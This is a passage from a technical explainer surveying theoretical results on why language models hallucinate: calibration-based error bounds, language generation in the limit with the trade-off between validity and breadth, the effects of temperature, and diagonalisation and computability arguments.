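error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

- The **error rate** is the probability that the model, writing freely, produces an error.
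- The **misclassification rate** is the share of the examiner's texts that the model judges wrongly.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total that the source gives to the same texts. (It has nothing to do with the δ of the 2024 theorem, which was the chance that the bound fails.)

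Suppose, for example, that there are ten facts, each with probability 0.1 in the source, and 1,000 falsehoods. The reply "I don't know" also counts as valid, although it never appears in the source. A model trained on eight of the facts gives each of them its correct probability. It spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the two unseen facts and the 1,000 falsehoods, so each of these gets about 0.0002, which is below the threshold of 0.001.

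As a classifier, this model correctly rejects every falsehood, but it also rejects the two unseen facts. The examiner shows one of those two in 10% of tests, so the misclassification rate is 10%. The model and the source both assign probability 0.8 to the texts above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then implies an error rate of at least 0.2 − 0.011 = 18.9%. The actual error rate is just under 20%.

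Suppose the model puts the spare 0.2 on "I don't know" instead. It now makes no errors, but it still fails to recognise the two unseen facts. This is consistent with the theorem because δ has risen to 0.2. The texts above the threshold now include "I don't know", and the model gives them a total probability of 1, while the source gives them 0.8. A model that abstains more often than its source is miscalibrated by this measure, even if its abstentions are sensible.

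### Errors above and below the threshold

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are the falsehoods it accepts. The examiner shows each falsehood with probability 1/(2|E|), so each accepted falsehood adds that much to the misclassification rate. The model writes each of these falsehoods with probability greater than 1/|E|, because that is the threshold. The model's error rate above the threshold is therefore at least twice the classifier's misclassification rate there.

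Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the classifier rejects. Let p(B) be the total probability that the source gives to texts below the threshold. The examiner draws from the source half the time, so these mistakes contribute p(B)/2 to the misclassification rate, and doubling gives p(B). The model gives the same texts a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model must therefore give errors below the threshold a total probability of at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the bounds for texts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

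The proof doesn't depend on transformers or on writing one word at a time. A model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has no truthful way to finish the sentence unless it knows the date, but people also speak one word at a time. OpenAI also argues that, leaving computation aside, any way of assigning probabilities to whole texts can be written as a series of next-word predictions.

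The theorem covers every kind of error, so it also applies when misclassification has causes other than unlearnable facts. For example, a network may be badly suited to a task such as counting letters, or a prompt may differ from anything in the training text. OpenAI's example of an unusual prompt is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

But the classifier in the theorem uses only the model's own probabilities. A statement it can't classify correctly may be easy to check by looking it up, so the result doesn't limit what a system with outside help could catch.

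### Birthdays, with the option to abstain

Adding prompts changes little in the proof. Each example becomes a prompt with a response, and |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of false responses to any prompt. The theorem assumes that the training data consist of dialogues whose prompts resemble those the model will later receive. OpenAI calls this assumption unrealistic and expects more errors when it doesn't hold.

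For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues give each prompt one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of the answers to other prompts. The source sometimes gives this answer and otherwise says "I don't know", and both responses count as valid. A question about a birthday therefore has two valid responses and 364 false ones. A prompt is a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, ignoring any "I don't know", and the singleton rate is the number of such prompts divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

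error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of false answers to any prompt.

Take 100 million training examples about birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20%. Then:

- the second term is 2/364, or about 0.0055
- the allowance for sampling error is (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000, or about 0.0146.

The bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, so a calibrated base model gives a false birthday for at least 18% of prompts. OpenAI's version of the example gives 20% because it leaves out the small corrections. The theorem also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate here is at most 20.1%, so a better proof could not raise the 18% bound by much.

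In the central step of their proof, given in a supplement, Kalai and colleagues imagine that the unseen birthdays are picked at random only after training has finished. They can do this because nothing in the training data depends on those birthdays. Suppose the trained model, used as a classifier, accepts 100 of the 365 possible dates for some person. It then has a 265/365 chance of rejecting the correct date, and on average it accepts 100/365 of the false ones. These two error rates add up to one, and the examiner shows valid and false answers equally often, so the classifier is wrong half the time. The same holds however many dates it accepts, so the model can do no better than chance on unseen birthdays. Doubling that 50% misclassification rate gives an error rate close to the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

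This improves the bound for birthdays. At 99% confidence, the corresponding term was 300/364 in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 bound, which made that bound vacuous, and it is now 2/364. The new proof assumes that answers to different prompts are independent, so lucky and unlucky guesses about different people's birthdays even out over many prompts. The proof therefore doesn't have to divide by the permitted chance of failure. The independence assumption fits birthdays well, except those of twins.

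This improvement makes the bound weaker for smaller datasets. With a million examples, the allowance for sampling error is 0.118, compared with 0.006 in the 2024 bound, and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops from 18% to about 8%. With 10,000 examples, the new bound no longer guarantees any errors.

Kalai and colleagues show that a training corpus with plenty of "I don't know" in it doesn't eliminate hallucination. Their calibrated algorithm repeats every answer it has seen. Given a new prompt, it abstains exactly as often as the source would and otherwise guesses. If writers say they don't know a certain person's birthday 40% of the time, the algorithm also abstains 40% of the time and invents a date the other 60%. To avoid inventing dates, the model would need to abstain whenever it doesn't know the answer itself, but the abstentions in its training text only record what the writers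 didn't know.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

These bounds say little about a model with a large δ, but OpenAI's rescaling argument gives a reason to expect a small one. The log loss that pretraining minimises, also called cross-entropy, is the average of −ln g(x) over texts from the source. Write T for the set of texts above the threshold. Suppose someone takes a trained model, multiplies the probability of every text in T by a factor s, and rescales the result so that all the probabilities again add up to one. The loss changes by

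ln(1 + (s − 1) × g(T)) − p(T) × ln s.

At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this expression is g(T) − p(T), which has absolute value δ. If δ is above zero, a small change to s lowers the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum.

For example, suppose the model gives T a total probability of 0.9 when the source gives it 0.8. Multiplying the model's probabilities for texts in T by 4/9, then rescaling all its probabilities to sum to 1, brings the total for T down to 0.8 and reduces the average loss by about 0.04 per text. The reduction is small, but training adjusts the network in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it should find this reduction if the network is flexible enough to make this sort of adjustment.

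Even a model that has learned nothing can have a small δ. If it gives every text the same probability, its δ is zero because no text is above the threshold. But δ is much easier to measure than the miscalibration in the 2024 theorem. An auditor can compare the share of training texts above the threshold with the share of the model's own texts above it.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a related result about a model's confidence in its answers. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering the probability of every wording of the answers it favours would reduce the loss. They show that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce the loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds all such adjustments when the model can predict, before writing its first word, how its answers will be distributed. It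 usually can for simple questions, but it can't for a maths problem that needs several steps.

Their experiments fit this explanation. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and that fine-tuned version after further training with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour some responses over others. Fine-tuning on examples still minimises cross-entropy, and the fine-tuned version stayed fairly well calibrated. The preference training used a different objective, and the resulting model was badly miscalibrated.

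The best-known evidence is a pair of plots for GPT-4 that OpenAI published in 2023 and both theoretical papers on calibration reprinted. They show how often the model answered multiple-choice questions correctly at each level of confidence. A perfectly calibrated model would follow the diagonal. The base model came close, but the version after reinforcement learning clearly departed from it. GPT-4 is now an old model, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback harm calibration even as accuracy improves.

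The damage may be partly superficial. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports a quick test of an assistant trained with human feedback, which looked very miscalibrated. Raising its temperature, a setting that spreads probability more evenly over the possible answers, largely corrected this, and the same setting worked for several tests. Reinforcement learning had made the model assign too much probability to its top answers, but its probabilities still held information about which answers were doubtful. The paper warns that heavier training might do harm that changing the temperature can't undo.

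It is harder to say what the GPT-4 plots imply about hallucination. Under the theorem, a model that makes no errors on unlearnable facts must be miscalibrated, so Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". But a miscalibrated model does not necessarily avoid these errors, because a model can also lose calibration by guessing too confidently. Nakkiran and colleagues found that miscalibrated assistants were typically overconfident. In 2024, Kalai and Vempala interpreted the same kind of calibration loss as a consequence of reducing hallucination. Presenting OpenAI's paper in December 2025, Vempala instead blamed post-training for penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error, which encourages confident guessing and destroys calibration. The plots can't show which reading is right, because the questions offered four answer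 choices and no way to abstain.

Part of the confusion arises because "calibration" has two meanings. δ compares the text a model produces with the text its source produces, while a confidence score compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated in the second sense, even though it hallucinates every time. A chatbot that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure may have a large δ, yet its confidence may still match its accuracy very well.

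### Whether hallucination is inevitable

OpenAI's preprint states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Its counterexample is a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it never makes a mistake. Such a program must have a large δ, and this one does, because ordinary text does not consist mostly of people saying they don't know. The *Nature* version omits this passage but still treats hallucination as a result of training objectives and evaluation incentives, not as an inherent defect of language models.

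Even for base models, "inevitable" is a little too strong, because the theorem guarantees errors only when the model is close to calibrated and the source contains things the model could not learn. A base model that recites its training text also makes no errors. OpenAI responds that such a model fails at a base model's job, which is to match the distribution of text.

The counterexample works only because the model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem for a model that must pick one of k answers, exactly one of which is correct. Its error rate is at least 2 × (1 − 1/k) times its misclassification rate at some threshold. This bound doesn't subtract δ, so giving up calibration doesn't help a model that can't abstain. For an unseen birthday, k is 365 and the misclassification rate averages one half, so the model is wrong 364 times in 365.

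The database program makes no errors, so W = 0, but it abstains on nearly everything people ask. One could object that it is therefore too narrow to matter. For critics who want a useful chatbot, eliminating hallucination means removing the errors while keeping the correct answers, which is more demanding.

Even that is almost possible in the theorem's simplified setting. In the birthday example, if the source always answers, the calibrated algorithm that guesses unseen birthdays gets about 80.05% of questions right and 19.95% wrong. If it abstained on every unseen birthday instead, it would get 80% right and none wrong, losing only one correct answer in about 1,800 questions.

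Real chatbots face a worse trade-off, for two reasons. The algorithm keeps a list of every question it has seen, but a neural network has no such list and has to estimate from imperfect signals whether it can answer correctly. Many guesses also have a much better than 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a model had a 50% chance of being right on each of a fifth of all questions, and couldn't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, abstaining on all those questions would lower its accuracy by ten percentage points.

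OpenAI concedes part of the objection when it says that accuracy will never reach 100%. This means that C, the share of correct answers, must stay below 100%, but it doesn't prevent W from being zero.

Cossio's claim that every computable language model must hallucinate seems to contradict OpenAI's position, since both concern errors on any possible question. Most of the disagreement is about whether "I don't know" counts as a valid answer, as OpenAI holds. The database with its calculator is itself a computable program, so Cossio's claim can hold for it only if "I don't know" sometimes counts as a failure. Neither side disputes that a program can be free of errors within a fixed domain, such as chemical symbols, where the database can answer every question without abstaining.

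For a general chatbot, the theorem shows only that a model must depart from the statistics of its training text to eliminate errors on unlearnable facts. It sets no lower limit on the errors of a model that does depart from them. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors largely to tests that give no credit for "I don't know". This is a claim about how developers train and select models, and the mathematics of pretraining can't settle it.

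## Avoiding falsehoods against covering everything that is true

OpenAI's database program never makes a mistake, but it leaves out nearly everything that is true. Researchers have also studied whether any learner that stops producing falsehoods must give up part of the truth. Their proofs use a game between a learner and an opponent rather than calibration or singletons. Mark Gold introduced this game in 1967 to study how anyone could learn a language from examples.

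### Learning from valid examples alone

In this theory, a language is a set of strings, usually infinite. It could be the set of all grammatical English sentences, or the set of all true statements, in which case everything outside it is a falsehood. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An opponent secretly picks one of them, the target K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language is the target, and it wins if every guess from some point on is correct. Nobody tells the learner whether a guess was right, and it never sees a string labelled as invalid.

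Gold proved that no learner can always win, even when the candidates are as simple as the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. The main danger is guessing too broadly, because if the learner guesses a language that contains all of K and more, no example from K can contradict the guess.

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed exactly which lists of candidate languages a learner can learn. Each language L on the list must have a "tell-tale", which is a finite set of strings from L. Any smaller language on the list that lies inside L must lack at least one of these strings. Once the learner has seen the whole tell-tale, it can guess L without risk of guessing too broadly. Few interesting infinite lists meet this condition.

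*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies an easier task, in which the learner must produce strings from the target language that have not yet appeared, but need not identify the language. The paper proves that one algorithm works for every countable list of infinite languages. ("Countable" means that the languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is true of all languages that grammars or computer programs can describe.) Whatever the target and the order of the examples, the algorithm eventually produces only new, valid strings.

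A learner can't simply generate from the first candidate until an example contradicts it, then move to the next. If the first candidate contains all of K and more, no example will ever contradict it, and the learner may keep producing falsehoods forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm favors smaller languages. A candidate is critical if it fits all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also fits them. The target eventually becomes critical and stays so. Any critical language further down the list is then a subset of the target, so the algorithm can safely generate from the last one it finds.

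However, that last critical language may keep shrinking as examples arrive, so the valid strings can come from an ever thinner part of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator, often produced only a few types of output. They left open whether every learner that becomes valid must lose breadth in this way.

### All the numbers, or all but one

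*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a small example. In a version with positive integers, the valid numbers are either all of them or all except one, and the learner doesn't know which. Suppose the opponent has revealed 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8.

Always naming a number larger than any seen so far, such as 9, is eventually safe, because the largest revealed number keeps growing and at some point passes the exception. But a learner that does this never goes back to name 4, 6 or 7.

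Now suppose the learner must keep a set of numbers it may name, and this set must eventually match the unseen valid numbers exactly. If the learner always includes every unseen number, it is right when there is no exception, but if 4 is the exception, 4 stays in the set forever. If it instead leaves out the smallest unseen number, it is eventually right when 4 is the exception, because 1, 2 and 3 appear and 4 never does. But if there is no exception, it always leaves out one valid number.

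No rule works in both cases. The opponent can hold back 4 while revealing the other numbers in order. If the learner never drops 4 from its set and 4 is the exception, the learner is wrong forever. If the learner drops 4, the opponent reveals it and holds back a different number until the learner drops that one too. If this repeats forever, the opponent reveals every number, so there was no exception, yet the learner has left out a valid number infinitely many times.

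A single labelled falsehood is enough to identify the exception. If 4 is labelled invalid, every other number must be valid. If there is no exception, the learner never receives such a label, so a learner that assumes all numbers are valid until told otherwise ends up right in both cases.

The loss in this example is tiny, since leaving out the smallest unseen number excludes at most one valid number at a time. Charikar and Pabbaraju describe a learner that ignores the examples and names every number in order. It names the exception once, makes no other errors and misses no valid number. This succeeds under their definition of breadth, exhaustive generation, which allows early errors and counts everything the learner has already said.

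But Charikar and Pabbaraju also give an example in which the loss is infinite. The valid numbers are either all the integers or all the integers from some unknown starting point upward. After seeing 0 to 1,000, a learner risks generating infinitely many falsehoods if it treats every negative number as valid, and missing infinitely many truths if it treats them all as invalid. The opponent can always reveal a slightly lower number, leaving the learner with the same choice. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that no algorithm achieves exhaustive generation here, even if it can make random choices and only has to succeed with a probability above one half.

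### When validity and breadth exclude each other

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that the conflict affects most collections of candidate languages. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The list of candidates is countable, and no learner could always identify the target from valid examples alone.
- The list is not trivial, which roughly means that a learner needs at least two examples before it can generate correctly.
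- The training examples are independent random draws from a distribution that can produce every string in K and no others.
- For any trained model and any string, a computer could in principle work out whether the model can ever produce that string.

A model is valid if it can't produce anything outside K, and it has breadth if it can produce every unseen string in K. Under these conditions, every learning algorithm has some target and some distribution for which its chance of producing a model that lacks validity or breadth does not fall to zero as the training data grow. If breadth is not required, some algorithm's chance of failure falls to zero exponentially fast.

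Next-token predictors meet the last condition. A computer can check whether such a model can produce a string by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive token and testing whether the product is above zero. The condition also holds for a language model that uses other programs, such as a code interpreter.

The proof shows that a model with both validity and breadth would reveal which strings are invalid. Any string that is neither among the training examples nor a possible output of the model must lie outside K. The learner could therefore label every string as valid or invalid. Gold had shown that a learner with such labels can identify the target from any countable list by always guessing the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. But the theorem assumes a list for which identification is impossible, so no such model can exist.

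Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, later removed the condition about computing a model's possible outputs. They showed that a learner can achieve validity and exact breadth if and only if the list passes Angluin's test. If the learner may miss finitely many strings, the list only has to pass a slightly easier test. The example with one exception passes this test, but the regular languages still fail it. If the model must also eventually stop changing, as a finished product does, this more lenient goal becomes as hard as exact breadth.

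These definitions depend only on whether a model can produce a string, however small the probability. A typical language model gives every string at least a tiny probability, so it has full breadth and is never valid, however rarely it errs. Some sampling methods make some strings impossible by discarding unlikely tokens. But a model asked for a Portuguese poet could name Fernando Pessoa 99.9% of the time and still have breadth, as long as each of the others had some chance of being named. The theorem therefore sets no minimum rate of hallucination, unlike the calibration bound.

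### Negative examples and feedback

Kalavasis and colleagues show that validity and breadth are both possible for every countable list if the learner is given negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid. They conclude that human feedback in post-training can be crucial. A person who rejects an answer supplies a negative example, which ordinary training text does not contain. Charikar and Pabbaraju study a learner that can query whether a string of its choice is valid, and they similarly compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

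The comparison is imperfect because every invalid string in Gold's setting eventually receives a correct label, while human raters see only a tiny fraction of what a chatbot might say and make mistakes. The example with one exception is also unusually favourable, because a single label rules out all candidates but one. If someone tells a model that a stranger was not born on 3 March, the chance that a random guess is right rises only from 1 in 365 to 1 in 364. Such feedback may still teach the model to decline questions about strangers' birthdays, which removes errors without adding breadth.

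The need for extra information also follows from Wu and colleagues' result that a learner may be unable to tell from truthful data which of two models is truthful. This is surprising because, with enough data, a learner can always choose from a finite set of models one that matches the source nearly as well as the best of them, up to a constant factor. In their simplest example, the training statements come from one set and the two models write only statements from two other sets, so the data give no evidence about which model to trust. It is as if all the data were about medicine while one model wrote only about law and the other only about history.

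Wu and colleagues' positive result, which is also about breadth, applies to a learner that knows in advance what family of rules the facts follow. They require the learned model to contain as much information as the source, which rules out mere recitation. Knowledge of how facts are structured can therefore partly replace negative examples. However, a learner that must choose from a fixed set of models may be forced to hallucinate even when there are only two models and two possible sets of facts.

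### How much of the truth a valid learner can cover

A learner that can't cover everything may still cover a lot. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) measures breadth as a share. Put the strings of K in a fixed order, for example by importance, and let O be the set of all strings that the learner ever produces. Its lower density is

lim inf, as n → ∞, of (number of the first n strings of K that are in O)/n.

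The lower limit means that the learner can't earn a high score by covering K well only at some values of n.

Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, report from their earlier work that, by this measure, one learner can guarantee a density of 1/2 for every countable list while eventually making no errors. The figure of 1/2 comes from the rules of the game. The learner produces one string for each example and gets no credit for strings that the opponent has already revealed. Even if the learner knew the target from the start, the opponent could still reveal about half of the strings first. If the learner may produce C strings per example, the benchmark rises to C/(C + 1), or 90% when C is nine.

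The integers with an unknown starting point show how this is possible. If the opponent reveals −1, −2, −3 and so on, the learner can answer with 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the opponent and learner each cover about half of the integers. If the opponent jumps to −100, every number above −100 becomes safe, and the learner can start giving the numbers the opponent skipped.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem. Density counts everything the learner generates during an endless game in which new examples keep arriving, while the theorem concerns what a model can generate at one moment. A chatbot that has finished training is closer to the theorem's setting.

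Average coverage can also hide large gaps, because a model might cover half of all true statements and still miss a whole topic. Kleinberg and Wei therefore use a stricter measure, which requires good coverage in every sufficiently large region. They arrange strings along a line or in a space of several dimensions, since language models commonly represent text as vectors.

On a line, for every value from 0 to 1/2 inclusive, Kleinberg and Wei construct a list containing a target for which that value is the best possible local coverage. A single learner can achieve the best value for every target on the list. In two or more dimensions, this is not always possible. A learner that does as well as possible for one target may have to do worse for another, so its designer must decide which targets matter most.

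### Accepting some errors in exchange for breadth

All these learners must eventually stop making errors. In *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) allow errors to continue forever as long as their share of the output falls to zero. For example, a learner might produce a falsehood only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, or about 20 times in the first million steps.

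Allowing increasingly rare errors helps when the opponent permanently withholds part of the target. This case is closer to real training data, since no corpus contains every true statement. Suppose the examples cover a steady 10% of the target. The best known guarantee is 5% coverage for a learner that must eventually stop making errors, but 90% for one that may keep making them increasingly rarely.

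A simple strategy shows why the gain is so large. The learner sticks to safe outputs most of the time, but in a shrinking share of its turns it works through every possible string, true or false. Given endless time, it eventually produces every true string that the examples left out, while the falsehoods become a negligible share of its output. No real system has endless time, so we can infer little from the 90% about what a chatbot could gain from a few more errors.

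Strauss and colleagues also relax the rule against repetition. If the learner may use any fixed share of its output, however small, to repeat strings that have already appeared, it can cover the whole target while its error rate falls to zero. Chatbot users often want the model to repeat a known truth.

However, the trade-off between errors and breadth depends on the collection, and allowing more errors does not always increase breadth. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study uncountable collections, whose members cannot all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For every error rate above zero, they construct a collection from which a learner can generate at that rate but at no lower one. They also construct a collection for which a learner can eventually stop making errors but covers a zero share of the valid outputs, however much it hallucinates.

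### Variety and temperature in real models

For users of a chatbot, the important question is how often it gives each valid answer, not whether it could ever do so. Developers can adjust this with the temperature, T. If a model gives answer i the probability pᵢ, a temperature of T changes it to

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely answers, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. Suppose a model, asked for a Portuguese poet, names Pessoa 60% of the time, Camões 20% and Florbela Espanca 10%. The other 10% is split evenly among ten invented names.

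| Temperature | Pessoa | Camões | Espanca | Invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.6% | 9.7% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30.5% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 39.4% |

The lower temperature nearly eliminates invented poets, but it also makes Espanca four times rarer. (The calculation treats each name as a single token. Real models apply the temperature to every token in turn, so the effect on whole answers is less regular.)

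Lowering the temperature reduces errors only when the likeliest answers are true. If the answer with 60% probability were a common misconception, a temperature of 0.5 would raise its probability to 87.6%. When the model has little information about the answer, as with a stranger's birthday, a very low temperature makes it repeat one date that is almost certainly wrong. A low temperature also hides the disagreement between repeated answers that some detectors rely on.

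Post-training can also narrow a model's answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that assistants were overconfident, meaning that an assistant's repeated answers agreed with one another more often than they were correct. This suggests that post-training can reduce variety without an equal gain in accuracy. However, the test questions had right answers, so variety had little value, and the result doesn't show that assistants lose valid answers to open requests such as the one for a poet.

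Allen-Zhu and Li trained small GPT models on artificial grammars and measured both accuracy and diversity. Kalavasis and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that a model can combine the two reasonably well, though not perfectly. Researchers know exactly which strings are valid in an artificial grammar, so they can measure what a model leaves out. There is no complete list of truths about the world, so a chatbot's omissions are much harder to measure than its false answers.

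A model's answers could become less varied because the people who rate them prefer one style or the best-known example, so even a clear drop in variety would not show that the model had given up valid answers to avoid false ones. A convincing test would compare the same model before and after training, at several temperatures, on open-ended questions with known sets of valid answers. It would report both the error rate and the share of the valid answers that the model gives. Without such comparisons, the evidence that chatbots face this trade-off is much weaker than the proofs about abstract learners.

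### Infinite languages and finite machines

Real models can produce only texts up to some maximum length, so the number of possible outputs is finite. Gold showed that a learner can identify the target from any finite list of languages, and also when every candidate language is finite, because the whole target eventually appears among the examples. So, strictly speaking, the impossibility theorem does not apply to a system with a fixed maximum length.

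But "eventually" can be far too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, so no corpus could contain more than a minute fraction of them. Even when the list of candidates is very short, there may be no limit on how many examples a learner needs. In an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, the target is either all strings or only those of even length. A learner that guesses "even" until it sees an odd-length string will end up right, but no fixed number of examples can guarantee this, because the opponent can make the wait for the first odd-length string arbitrarily long.

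The example with one exception also has a finite version. Suppose the valid numbers are either all those from 1 to 1,000,000 or all but one of them, and the learner has seen 999,000. It still can't tell whether one of the other thousand is invalid. If it names them all, it may state one falsehood, but if it names none, it leaves out at least 999 truths. Most people would probably accept one error in a thousand here, although under the infinite theory any permanent error is a failure.

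The trade-off is far more severe under the assumptions of Das and Srivastava, where a model can avoid errors only by saying almost nothing new. Their proof uses a finite set of statements, such as all texts that fit within a model's maximum length. The severity of the trade-off thus depends more on how many of the plausible unseen statements are true than on whether the language is infinite.

A finite model can also come close to both validity and breadth if it learns its source well. Wu and colleagues note that if a model's probabilities are within a total variation distance of 1% from those of a truthful source, it hallucinates at most 1% of the time. By the same reasoning, the statements the model can never produce make up at most 1% of what the source says. Getting that close is hard when many facts appear only once or not at all in the training data.

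Limited memory also makes the task harder for real machines. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner can remember every example, whereas a neural network has to compress its training data. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes concurrent work by Flammarion and colleagues on how a learner's memory affects how much of the target it acquires.

A finished system can also get information that the theorem's learner never receives. For example, a reliable reference work or fact-checker can show that a particular statement is false, so the theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult one. The theorem still applies to a model with only a code interpreter, because the interpreter adds no facts about the target.

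## Limits from computability, memory and the transformer design

The learners in Gold's game have unlimited time and memory. Real language models are computer programs with fixed storage, and nearly all are transformers. Each of these facts has been used to argue that hallucination can't be eliminated. Some of the arguments would apply equally to a person, while others concern faults that engineers have already found ways to avoid.

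### A world that contradicts every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that accepts any text and always stops with an answer. They represent the truth as a function f, which gives the one correct answer to each text. By their definition, a model hallucinates if its answer differs from f's on at least one text, however many correct examples it has been trained on.

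Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. First, list all the models of some broad kind, such as all those that run in polynomial time. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate entry. Next, list all possible questions and write down every model's answer to each. Finally, choose the truth so that it contradicts model 1 on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on down the diagonal:

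| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list now gets at least one question wrong. More training doesn't help, because the order of the list ensures that no entry has trained on its own diagonal question. If a developer teaches model 3 the answer to question 3, the retrained model is a different entry further down the list, with its own diagonal question.

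A small change makes the number of errors infinite for every model. Let the correct answer to question n differ from the answers that the first n models give to it. (This needs more than two possible answers, but there are enough possible texts.) Model 21, for example, is then wrong about question 21 and every later one. The argument also works for any single model if the list consists of that model at successive stages of its training.

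A program could compute the correct answers in this construction, so the models don't fail because the answers are uncomputable. But these correct answers are unusual because they depend on what the models output. Nobody has shown that the facts of chemistry or history contradict language models' answers in this way.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a more natural example, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a model erred on only finitely many such questions, adding a list of corrections to it would produce the program that Turing ruled out. A model that always answers yes or no must therefore make infinitely many errors.

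Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli also consider problems that a program can solve, but only slowly. For instance, a list of every 30-letter string of a's and b's has over a billion entries.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

None of these proofs gives an error rate. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. Model 21, which is wrong about question 21 and every later question, errs about once in a million questions. Model 1 is wrong every time, yet the theorem applies equally to both models.

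Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this point in general form in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that every model fails on infinitely many inputs, and they allow the truth to be anything, even something no program could compute. They describe a training method whose probability of hallucinating falls below any chosen level, given enough correct examples. The method memorises the answers to short questions and returns a blank for anything it hasn't stored. It works because very long questions must be rare, whatever people tend to ask.

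The method needs an impractical amount of data. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, the formula gives more than 10^30 examples. Suzuki and colleagues don't propose that anyone use it. They conclude that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is to blame, not the diagonal argument. This is a convincing reply to that argument, but it gives little reason to expect negligible error rates from real models, because they also show that, without further assumptions, no method could manage with much less data in the worst case.

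Abstention also weakens the diagonal argument. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem about single models doesn't apply to a model with access to outside knowledge. They correctly maintain that once a model answers any question beyond its training data, there is some possible world in which the answer is wrong, but that world need not be ours.

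### Conditions unlike the past

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, also rejects the diagonal argument. Xu argues that real inputs have a maximum length and are therefore finite in number, that a question can have several correct answers, and that "I don't know" should not simply count as an error.

Xu nevertheless concludes that hallucination is inevitable, assuming that a system must handle tasks and conditions that its past experience doesn't represent. Bertrand Russell's turkey illustrates the problem. It is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, but one day it is slaughtered instead.

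This argument separates errors by cause. Outdated answers used to be true, and Xu doesn't count them as hallucination. False memorisation contradicts something in the training data, and developers can in principle correct it because the data are finite. False generalisation extends a pattern to a case where it doesn't hold, and no amount of past data can rule that out. A second model trained to catch such errors would also have to generalise, so it would sometimes fail.

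The limit applies to anyone who makes predictions beyond their experience but, like the diagonal argument, it doesn't show how often errors occur. A system could again avoid the errors by declining to answer. Xu thinks this gives up too much, because a system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x ought to work out 1 × 2, even if it has never seen the question. The errors are therefore inevitable only for a system that has to keep answering new questions.

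### How many facts fit in a model

To correct every false memory, a model also needs enough capacity to store the correct facts. Researchers measure this capacity in bits, where one bit can distinguish between two equally likely options. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits to store, because it could be any of roughly 500 years.

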